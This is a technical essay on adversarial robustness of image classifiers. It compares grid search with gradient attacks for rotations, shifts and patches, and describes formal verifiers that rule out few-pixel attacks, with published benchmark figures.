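On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues let CornerSearch and Sparse-RS change up to 50 pixels per image, with up to 600,000 queries per image for CornerSearch and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. CornerSearch left 18% of images correctly classified on one network and 28% on another, in a sample of 100, while Sparse-RS left 1.8% and 4.2%, in a sample of 500. CornerSearch used about two-thirds of its queries before it tested its first pair of pixels.

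## When does exhaustive search beat the gradient?

A complete search is impractical when an attack can change several pixels, but other kinds of change have only a few parameters. For these, researchers can test a grid of settings across the whole allowed range and compare the results with those of a gradient-based method.

### Rotating and shifting an image

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) looked for adversarial inputs by rotating and shifting images. Each change has three parameters: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet.

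The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings. The gradient method was projected gradient descent on the angle and the two shifts instead of the pixel values. It started from a random setting and took 200 steps, each 1% of the range, so it could in principle cross the whole range twice. A third method tried ten random settings and kept the one on which the network did worst.

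The grid and the gradient method require similar amounts of computation, at 775 and about 600 forward-pass units. The table shows accuracy under each attack. "Varied training" means that the network was trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Network | No attack | One random setting | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst of ten | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
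| MNIST, trained against small changes to every pixel | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, varied training | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, varied training | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

Grid search was far stronger than the gradient method on every network. Ten random tries were also far stronger on most networks, with a sixtieth of the computation. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random setting. Since the gradient method started from a random setting, the steps seem to have added almost nothing. On the last network, accuracy was slightly higher under the gradient attack than with no attack.

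In the second row, a grid search over rotations and shifts cuts the network's accuracy to about 1%, but someone who tested only with the gradient would wrongly conclude that it stays at 81%.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from rotation. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, testing only the 31 angles left 24.71% of images correctly classified, while testing only the 25 shifts left 66.17%. Rotating an image also cuts off its corners, which might have removed information necessary for classification. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and retraining the networks on bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

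### Why the gradient gets stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift for a few images and saw many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient method climbs the nearest peak and stays there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

A made-up example with one parameter, the angle, shows the effect. The margin has the following values at different angles and changes steadily between them.

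| Angle | −30° | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A gradient search that starts from the upright image moves to 10° and stops there, with a margin of 0.2. The network misclassifies the image near −20°, but a gradient search reaches that error only if it starts between −30° and −10°, and a random start falls in that range a third of the time. Testing all seven angles in the table takes seven forward passes and always finds the error.

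Rotation probably makes the loss uneven because it moves the picture so far. Turning a CIFAR-10 image by 30° moves the middle of each edge about eight pixels, so the colour at a given pixel location can change several times along the way. The gradient at the starting angle depends only on the colours right next to each location, so it is a poor guide to the colours that will be there after ten more degrees.

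Gradient search is more reliable for small changes to every pixel than for rotations and shifts. Mądry and colleagues had found that gradient runs from 100,000 random starts ended at similar losses, so one or two runs give a fair idea of the worst case. The number of parameters may matter as much as the shape of the loss surface. A search over an angle and two shifts has fewer ways to leave a poor local maximum than a search that can change 3,072 pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradient search gets stuck on rotations and shifts because they have so few dimensions.

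The gradient method was run from one random start, and ten random settings with no gradient steps beat it. Splitting the same budget of 600 units into 20 runs of ten steps would surely have done better, though perhaps mainly because it would have tested 20 starting points.

As with single pixels, random trials work well only when many of the candidates succeed. Most images in these tests had few successful settings, but for a sizeable minority more than 20% of settings succeeded, so ten random tries would find one at least 89% of the time. Ten tries are therefore usually enough for these easier images, and the remaining 765 queries are for the rest.

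### What lies between the grid points

A grid search shows only how the network behaves at the settings it tests. Neighbouring points were 2° and 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10, but 2° and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet, so the ImageNet grid skipped most of the allowed shifts. The 31.42% in the table is therefore an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and perhaps a loose one. Testing every whole-pixel shift at all 31 angles would have taken 49 × 49 × 31 = 74,431 queries per image.

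Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, measured how many more errors a finer grid finds. The finer grid combined ten shifts along each axis with 75 angles, for 7,500 settings, nearly ten times as many as the coarser grid. It lowered the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks from 68.14% to 65.69%, from 70.35% to 68.28% and from 75.89% to 74.58%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The extra queries therefore found few new errors, but these networks had all been trained to resist rotations and shifts, and a finer grid might find more errors in a network without that training.

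Yang and colleagues also found that the gradient attack was weaker than grid search. One of their CIFAR-10 networks kept 88.84% accuracy under the gradient attack but 64.26% under the 775-point grid. They had trained that network against the gradient attack, which may have widened the gap.

A grid search can also miss errors when the network is designed to handle the shifts on the grid. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested the vision transformer XCiT on every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels, a grid of 13 × 13 = 169 shifts in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. A version designed to ignore whole-pixel shifts kept its unshifted accuracy of 81.3% on this grid, but fell to 78.2% on a second grid of 169 shifts spaced half a pixel apart.

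If whole-pixel shifts make no difference to a network, even the second grid's 169 settings reduce to four, because a shift of half a pixel is equivalent to one of 1.5 or 2.5. Michaeli and Soudry expect accuracy to fall further with other fractions of a pixel.

To rule out errors between the tested angles, the searcher needs a limit on how fast the margin can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the margin never changes by more than 0.3 per degree and the tested angles are 2° apart. Every angle is then within 1° of a tested one, so if all the tested margins are at least 0.4, every margin in the range is at least 0.1 and no angle causes an error. If the limit is 0.5 per degree, the same margins are not enough to rule out errors, and the tested angles have to be less than 1.6° apart. Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for a deep network is NP-hard.

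Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, present a search called GeoRobust that doesn't need the constant in advance. It divides the range unevenly, with more tests where an error seems likely:

1. Treat all the allowed settings as one box, and test the setting at its centre.
2. Test points a third of the box's length to either side of the centre, along each parameter, and cut the box into thirds around them.
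3. For each box, estimate the lowest margin it could contain as the margin at its centre minus K times half its longest side, where K is the unknown constant.
4. Pick the boxes that would look most promising for some value of K, and divide them in the same way.

A large K favours big boxes, where the margin can differ more from its value at the centre, while a small K favours boxes with a low margin at the centre. The method therefore explores the whole range while searching more finely around the worst setting found so far. GeoRobust also takes extra boxes in each round to use GPU batching.

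If the margin changes continuously, GeoRobust is certain to get arbitrarily close to the worst case, because it eventually divides every box. This can take as many queries as a full grid, which is 3⁹ = 19,683 for three parameters cut into thirds three times. If the search stops early, it can give a lower bound on the margin, but that bound is not proven, because GeoRobust estimates K from the points it has tested. Formal methods avoid this problem by bounding the whole set of transformed images, as *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) does for rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing.

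### Newer systems

The networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested are nearly ten years old. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) searched for the worst small shift on larger, more recent models. They moved the crop within a slightly bigger photograph, which imitates a small turn of the camera. On DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of images, at least one one-pixel shift changed the label for 6.6% of images. At nine pixels, the figure was 15.8%, but a random shift changed the label only 4.1% of the time, so a single random trial misses most of the vulnerable images. ResNet-50, an older network, was much less stable, and the worst nine-pixel shift changed the label for 30.2% of images.

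Those tests didn't include a gradient attack. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) compares one with other searches on a system that helps aircraft land. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. An attack succeeds if rotating the image, with or without changing its contrast, puts the calculated position more than 1,000 metres off.

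On 100 images, Auto-PGD did no better than random search when only the angle could vary, and did worse when the contrast could vary too. GeoRobust caused the most failures at every limit. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, Auto-PGD's median error levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

This agrees with the older results, but the system has a complication that image classifiers lack. When the network fails to find the runway, Theau and Ducoffe count that as an error of 5,000 metres. The error then jumps from one angle to the next, and the slope before the jump doesn't indicate that it is coming, which may partly explain Auto-PGD's poor result. They also had to replace the geometric program with a differentiable one. The two gave similar median errors, but the replacement was occasionally far off.

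### Where to put a patch

Some changes combine a small search with a huge one. An adversarial patch is a block of neighbouring pixels, like a sticker, that may take any colours. A 50 × 50 patch has 175 × 175 = 30,625 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image. At 10,000 images a second, an exhaustive search could test a given patch in every position in about three seconds. Testing every possible colouring is infeasible, because even if each colour channel is limited to its minimum or maximum value, the patch's 2,500 pixels have 8²⁵⁰⁰ colourings, a number with 2,258 digits.

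Scanning the positions first and then designing the content can miss the best position, because the best position depends on what the patch shows. A plain grey patch might lower the margin by 0.1 at position A and 0.3 at position B, while the best possible patch lowers it by 1.0 at A and 0.6 at B. Designing a separate patch for every position would avoid this, but with 100 gradient steps per position it would take about 9.2 million units per image, or 15 minutes at the assumed rate.

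Practical methods therefore alternate between changing the patch's position and changing its contents. The patch version of Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, starts with random coloured squares inside the patch. Each trial either moves the patch to a random nearby position or recolours a small square within it. As in the pixel version, the search keeps a change only if it improves the objective, and it makes smaller changes over time.

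Croce and colleagues compared this with LOAP, a white-box attack that also searches for a position but designs the content with projected gradient descent. They ran LOAP with true gradients and with gradients estimated from queries. The table shows success rates on 500 ImageNet photographs. The black-box methods had 10,000 queries per image for the smaller patch and 50,000 for the larger one.

| Attack | 20 × 20 patch, any wrong label, VGG | Same, ResNet | 40 × 40 patch, chosen wrong label, VGG | Same, ResNet |
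|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, true gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |
| Random search | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| LOAP, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |

True gradients help here because the patch's content has so many values, 1,200 in the smaller patch and 4,800 in the larger. They beat random search by much more on the larger patch, although the task there was also harder. Estimated gradients do badly for the same reason. Estimating one gradient by probing all 1,200 values up and down would take 2,400 queries, nearly a quarter of the budget. The table doesn't compare the methods at equal computation, since it doesn't report how much LOAP used with true gradients.

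None of these attacks scanned every position, so we can't tell from the results how often they settled on a poor one. Testing one fixed 20 × 20 patch at every position would take 42,025 queries, more than four times the limit, while random search needed a median of fewer than 440 queries for the whole attack. An attacker who needs only one adversarial input can evidently find a good enough position with few queries.

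With several patches, scanning soon becomes impractical. Two identical 50 × 50 patches can go in about 469 million pairs of positions. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, note that the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of patches, and that the positions have no direct gradient. They say earlier attacks simplified the problem by fixing the positions, fixing the content or using only one patch.

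Their own method chooses pixel positions and colours together. It uses gradients to design a change to the whole image, then estimates how useful each pixel is by averaging the loss over many random selections that include it. It keeps the most useful pixels or blocks, redesigns their colours and narrows the selection again. In one example, it narrows the full image to 32,768 pixels, then 8,192, then 224. Those 224 pixels form 56 blocks of 2 × 2, which could be arranged in roughly 10¹⁸⁸ ways.

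### When a grid is the better choice

Enumeration has the advantage when the change has few free parameters, the loss surface is rough and queries are cheap.

The number of parameters matters most. With ten values for each, a grid takes 1,000 queries for three parameters, 100,000 for five and ten billion for ten. Taking 200 gradient steps uses as much compute as 600 queries, regardless of the number of parameters. The grid therefore takes less compute only below about three parameters, although fast hardware makes somewhat larger grids practical.

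Having few parameters isn't enough for exhaustive search to beat the gradient. If the margin were linear in the angle and the shifts, one gradient would identify the worst setting in 4 units, including the check, and the rest of a grid's queries would be unnecessary. On a rough surface, a grid can also miss errors that fall in bands narrower than the gaps between its points. A grid works best when the surface has many separate peaks, each wide enough to contain a grid point. Rotations and shifts seem to fit this case, since the 7,500-point grid found only a few errors that the 775-point grid had missed.

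Whether trying all 775 settings in the grid is practical depends on the task. On a GPU, they fit in two batches of up to 512 images, which favours the grid. At $0.001 per query, the grid would cost 78 cents per image. Ten random settings would cost one cent and still fool the network on most of the CIFAR-10 images on which the grid succeeds.

Grid search is too slow for training, because it has to run on every image at every step. Engstrom and colleagues instead trained on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. The gradient is a poor way to measure robustness to these changes, but it can still find useful training examples. Yang and colleagues found that five gradient steps could work even better. With the same added penalty for inconsistent predictions, networks trained with gradient steps had 78.89% accuracy on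 CIFAR-10 when tested with grid search, compared with 77.34% for those trained on the worst of ten.

A single-pixel corner search of a colour image is a grid search over five parameters. Each extra pixel adds five more, so a 20-pixel budget requires searching over 100 parameters.

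## Can all combinations of pixels be ruled out without trying each one?

A failed attack does not prove that an image has no adversarial version. When Sparse-AutoAttack could change up to three pixels per image on a standard CIFAR-10 network, it failed on 20.6% of images. A complete search of corner values, where each colour channel is at its minimum or maximum, would take 106 days for each of these images and would still miss the intermediate colours.

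A formal verifier can settle whether such an image has an adversarial input. It calculates a lower bound on the margin that holds whatever colours the chosen pixels take. If this bound is positive for every set of pixels within the budget, no adversarial input exists within that budget. The proof applies only to that image, network and budget. Deng and colleagues show images that they verified at one budget but that had adversarial inputs when one more pixel could change.

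A failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. The calculated bound may be negative even though the true margin never is.

### One bound for every shade

Suppose that a grey pixel with shade t, from 0 for black to 1 for white, feeds two units. One computes t − 0.4 and the other 0.6 − t. Each outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and

margin = first output + second output − 0.1.

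Black and white both give a margin of 0.5, but those two trials don't rule out an error somewhere in between. The verifier uses the fact that a unit's output is never less than its sum. The first output is therefore at least t − 0.4 and the second at least 0.6 − t, so

margin ≥ (t − 0.4) + (0.6 − t) − 0.1 = 0.1.

The shade cancels out, so the bound holds for every real value of t. The bound is also exact here, because the margin falls to 0.1 between shades 0.4 and 0.6. A cruder method, which uses only the fact that each output is at least zero, gives a bound of −0.1, which is too low to show that the margin stays positive.

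Bounds for real networks are usually looser. If a unit's output counts against the correct class, the verifier bounds that output from above with a straight line. For a unit whose sum ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, the usual line is up to 0.24 too high. For a range of −0.1 to 0.1, it is at most 0.05 too high. These errors build up from layer to layer. Letting fewer pixels change narrows the ranges and tightens the bound.

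For a deep network, the verifier traces the lines back through the layers to the pixels. This gives a linear function of the pixel values that the margin can't fall below. To find the function's minimum, the verifier moves each channel value to whichever end of its range lowers the function most. The arithmetic is the same as for the add score used in gradient attacks, but this minimum is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, because the lines allow for units switching on and off.

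The verifier has to work with blocks of pixels smaller than the whole image, and together the blocks must cover every combination that the budget allows. It can't let every pixel change at once, because the resulting region would contain every possible image, and no useful network gives them all the same label.

### Fewer blocks than combinations

If no change to pixels 1, 3 and 7 together can fool the network, then no change to just two of them can either. One proof for the block {1, 3, 7} covers three pairs. The four pixels {1, 3, 7, 8} form six pairs. Each pair is in at least one of the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, so three proofs are enough to cover all six pairs.

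A collection of blocks like this is called a covering design. Some pairs here appear in two blocks, which is wasted work. The Fano plane, a classic arrangement of seven points, avoids this with the seven blocks {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7} and {3, 5, 6}. Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one of them.

The savings grow quickly with block size. A block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million sets of five. A 28 × 28 image has 2.4 × 10¹² such sets, and the table shows the smallest number of blocks that could cover them all if no set fell in more than one block. Real designs need more blocks because some sets are covered more than once.

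| Pixels per block | Sets of five in each block | Blocks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,400 |

Larger blocks are also harder to verify, because the bound has to hold while more pixels change. The best block size depends on the network and the image, so the verifier has to estimate it.

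### Prove, split and solve

Calzone, which Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen introduced in 2023, combines bounds and covering designs into a complete method:

1. Draw random blocks of various sizes, and record how often the bound proves them safe and how long it takes.
2. Use these figures to choose the block sizes with the shortest expected total time.
3. Cover the image with large blocks and compute a bound for each.
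4. Discard every block with a positive bound. Cover each of the others with smaller blocks, and repeat.
5. If a block has shrunk to the size of the pixel budget and still fails, pass it to an exact solver.

The exact solver gives each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The solver searches the possible settings, ruling out groups of them at a time, until it finds an adversarial input or proves that there is none. This can take a very long time, so the method works best when few blocks need the exact solver.

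In a made-up example with a budget of two, the bound for {1, 3, 7, 8} is −0.4, so the verifier splits the block into the three blocks above. Their bounds are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Only {3, 7, 8} fails, so the verifier splits it into pairs. The pairs {3, 7} and {3, 8} pass, but {7, 8} has a bound of −0.05. The exact solver then finds that the lowest margin for that pair is 0.02, so all six pairs are safe.

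That took seven bounds and a call to the solver, more work than bounding the six pairs directly. Splitting saves work on real images because most large blocks pass. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, the 2024 paper on Calzone's successor, CoVerD, describes a run in which up to four pixels could change. The run started with 292,561 blocks and needed 659,326 bounds, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels. It took 23.5 minutes and never called the exact solver.

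### Better designs and tighter bounds

Most verifiers handle small changes to every pixel. Shapira (2025) notes in *Neural Network Robustness Verification of Few-Pixel Attacks* that very little work covers limits on the number of pixels changed. Progress since Calzone has come from choosing better blocks and computing tighter bounds for them.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, whose designs can have blocks of different sizes, while each of Calzone's designs uses blocks of a single size. For example, removing point 7 from the Fano plane leaves three blocks of two points and four blocks of three, which together still cover every pair of the remaining six points. CoVerD predicts the distribution of block sizes in each candidate design, uses it to estimate the verification time, and picks the design with the shortest estimate.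 It was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times as fast at five.

Both tools prove more than they need to. With a budget of five pixels and a block of 50, they require the label to stay the same even when all 50 change at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes this unnecessary requirement with its top-t bound, where t is the pixel budget. The bound adds up only the t most harmful contributions instead of all of them.

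Their example has three inputs that each range from −1 to 1, and at most two of them can change. One unit computes a sum that is 3.95 for the original input. Changing each input alone can lower this sum by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. If all three could change, the sum could fall to −12. With only two changes, it can't fall below 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. This small difference raises the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output can't be negative.

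The set of inputs within a pixel budget isn't convex, which makes gradient attacks harder but doesn't loosen the bound at this step. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it, so the top-t bound is exact for the linear function. Any looseness comes from replacing the units with straight lines.

That is still too loose to handle a whole image at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried this with a budget of one pixel on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. They took the true number of safe images from Calzone.

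| Network | Correctly classified | Safe from every one-pixel change | Proved with a single top-t bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
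| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. The single bound worked on almost every safe image for the fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It proved nothing on the last four networks, so the verifier still has to split the image into blocks.

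The Calzone counts are useful because they cover every colour at every location. On the CIFAR-10 network, changing one pixel could fool the network on nine of the 70 correctly classified images, or 13%. Zhao and colleagues had used evolutionary searches on two adversarially trained networks and found rates of 14.0% and 9.7%. The networks differ and 70 images is a small sample, but the similar rates suggest that the evolutionary searches didn't miss a large share of the vulnerable images.

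With the top-t bound, CoVerD can verify larger blocks of pixels, so it needs fewer of them. On CoVerD's hardest tests, the bound made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Verification was sometimes slower with the bound, but only on images that took minutes at most with or without it.

### Fixing some pixels and leaving the rest open

In CoVerD, all the changed pixels must lie inside one block. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues introduced in November 2026, allows some of them to lie elsewhere. For example, one proof can cover every change that includes pixels 1 and 3 and up to three others anywhere in the image. With a budget of five on a 28 × 28 image, that proof covers about 79 million sets of five pixels. The image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and if the proof succeeds for every pair, together the proofs cover all 2.4 ×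 10¹² sets of five.

The bound is tighter for changes that must include particular pixels. Suppose that the linear function is 19 for the original image and that the five most harmful pixels can lower it by 6, 5, 4, 4 and 3. Together they could lower it to −3, so a single bound over the whole image fails. If pixels 1 and 3 can each lower it by only 1, a five-pixel change that includes both can include only three others. The function can then fall no lower than 19 − 1 − 1 − 6 − 5 − 4 = 2, so the proof succeeds for these changes.

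If the proof for a pair fails, FocusBranch adds each possible third pixel to that pair. It can skip many of the resulting triples. For example, if {1, 3} failed but {1, 5} passed, {1, 3, 5} needs no check because the proof for {1, 5} covers every set that contains that pair. FocusBranch can also start with larger groups of pixels and split them with covering designs, as CoVerD does. It first samples both kinds of group, then picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

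Deng and colleagues compared the three tools with a budget of five pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They tested 11 networks on 100 greyscale images each, leaving out images that a network misclassified or that had a known adversarial input within the budget. This left 740 candidate image-network pairs.

| Tool | Fully connected networks (421 candidates) | Convolutional networks (319 candidates) | All 740 |
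|---|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| CoVerD with the top-t bound | 179 | 196 | 375 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |

Successful proofs with FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones, using four GPUs. A full search using only black and white would take about 250 years per image.

The comparison favours FocusBranch in some respects. CoVerD's own tests allowed five hours per image, so the shorter limit probably explains part of its low score. Five of the six fully connected networks had also been trained with a method designed to make sparse changes easier to rule out.

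On convolutional networks, the improvement comes mainly from processing many blocks at once on each GPU, which the older tools can't do. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing and ran a similar set of tests, FocusBranch verified 140 cases on convolutional networks and CoVerD with the top-t bound verified 155. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified more cases, 292 to 197. Each unit in the early layers of a convolutional network depends on only a small patch of the image, so a bound tends to depend heavily on a few pixels. If even one changed pixel can be anywhere, it can be one of those few, which loosens the bound. FocusBranch therefore nearly always confines all the changes to one block on these networks, as CoVerD does.

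Across budgets of three to six pixels, FocusBranch completed 2,799 proofs and called the exact solver in only 206 of them, or 7.4%. Giving the whole problem to the solver worked for no cases on convolutional networks and for 1,245 on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch worked for 1,599.

### Attack first, then prove

Trying to verify an image that has an adversarial input wastes time, because the proof can't succeed. FocusBranch also takes a long time to show this, because it works through all its large groups before it reaches the small ones that it can pass to the exact solver. Deng and colleagues therefore ran the gradient attack σ-zero on the grey images first, recorded the smallest budget at which each image was known to fail, and tried to verify it only at smaller budgets.

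The next table combines their results for the 11 networks, which classified 1,058 of the 1,100 cases correctly. Most of the known adversarial inputs could come from a quick attack, but the count also includes any that the verifiers found. The last column gives the resulting limits on robust accuracy.

| Pixel budget | Adversarial input known | Proved safe | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
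| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 76.3% to 77.2% |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 58.3% to 67.3% |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 33.4% to 58.7% |

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. At three pixels the bounds are equal, so the robust accuracy of these networks on these images is known exactly. At six pixels they differ by 25 percentage points, and a better attack or verifier could narrow the gap.

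Attacks can also expose faulty verification software. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used program for computing bounds, reported some images as verified even though adversarial inputs were already known for them. The underlying method is sound, but the code treated every input value as lying between 0 and 1, while some of the networks used a different scale. Rounding can also cause errors. A proof about a network's exact weights doesn't necessarily hold for a compressed version with less precise weights.

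### How far proofs reach

Most of these results are for small networks and 28 × 28 grey images. The 11 networks in the comparison have between 384 and 4,504 units. Deng and colleagues tested one larger MNIST network, with 34,688 units, but only for combinations of three pixels. They allowed an hour per image and verified eight of nine candidates, in an average of 13 minutes.

On CIFAR-10, they tested ten images on one network with 4,852 units, also at three pixels. They relied on adversarial inputs that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had reported instead of using σ-zero, which counts channel values rather than pixels. That left five candidates. FocusBranch verified three of them in less than two and a half minutes each and a fourth in about 13 minutes, but ran out of time on the fifth.

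Colour images are hard because three colour pixels have nine channel values that can each vary across their whole range, which makes the bounds loose. Many blocks then fail, and the exact solver has much more left to check. The difficulty doesn't come from the number of combinations, since a CIFAR-10 image has about 178 million sets of three pixels, nearly 14,000 times fewer than the sets of five in a grey 28 × 28 image.

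Some guarantees avoid this problem by changing how the classifier decides. In randomised ablation, the classifier labels many copies of the image, each showing only a few random pixels, and the most common label wins. If each copy shows 45 of 784 pixels, changing five pixels can affect only about 26% of the copies on average. A label with more than about 76% of the votes therefore still wins after any five-pixel change, whatever the new colours. The calculation is the same for a network of any size. However, the guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, and every prediction takes many forward passes. If the copies are a random sample, the vote shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.
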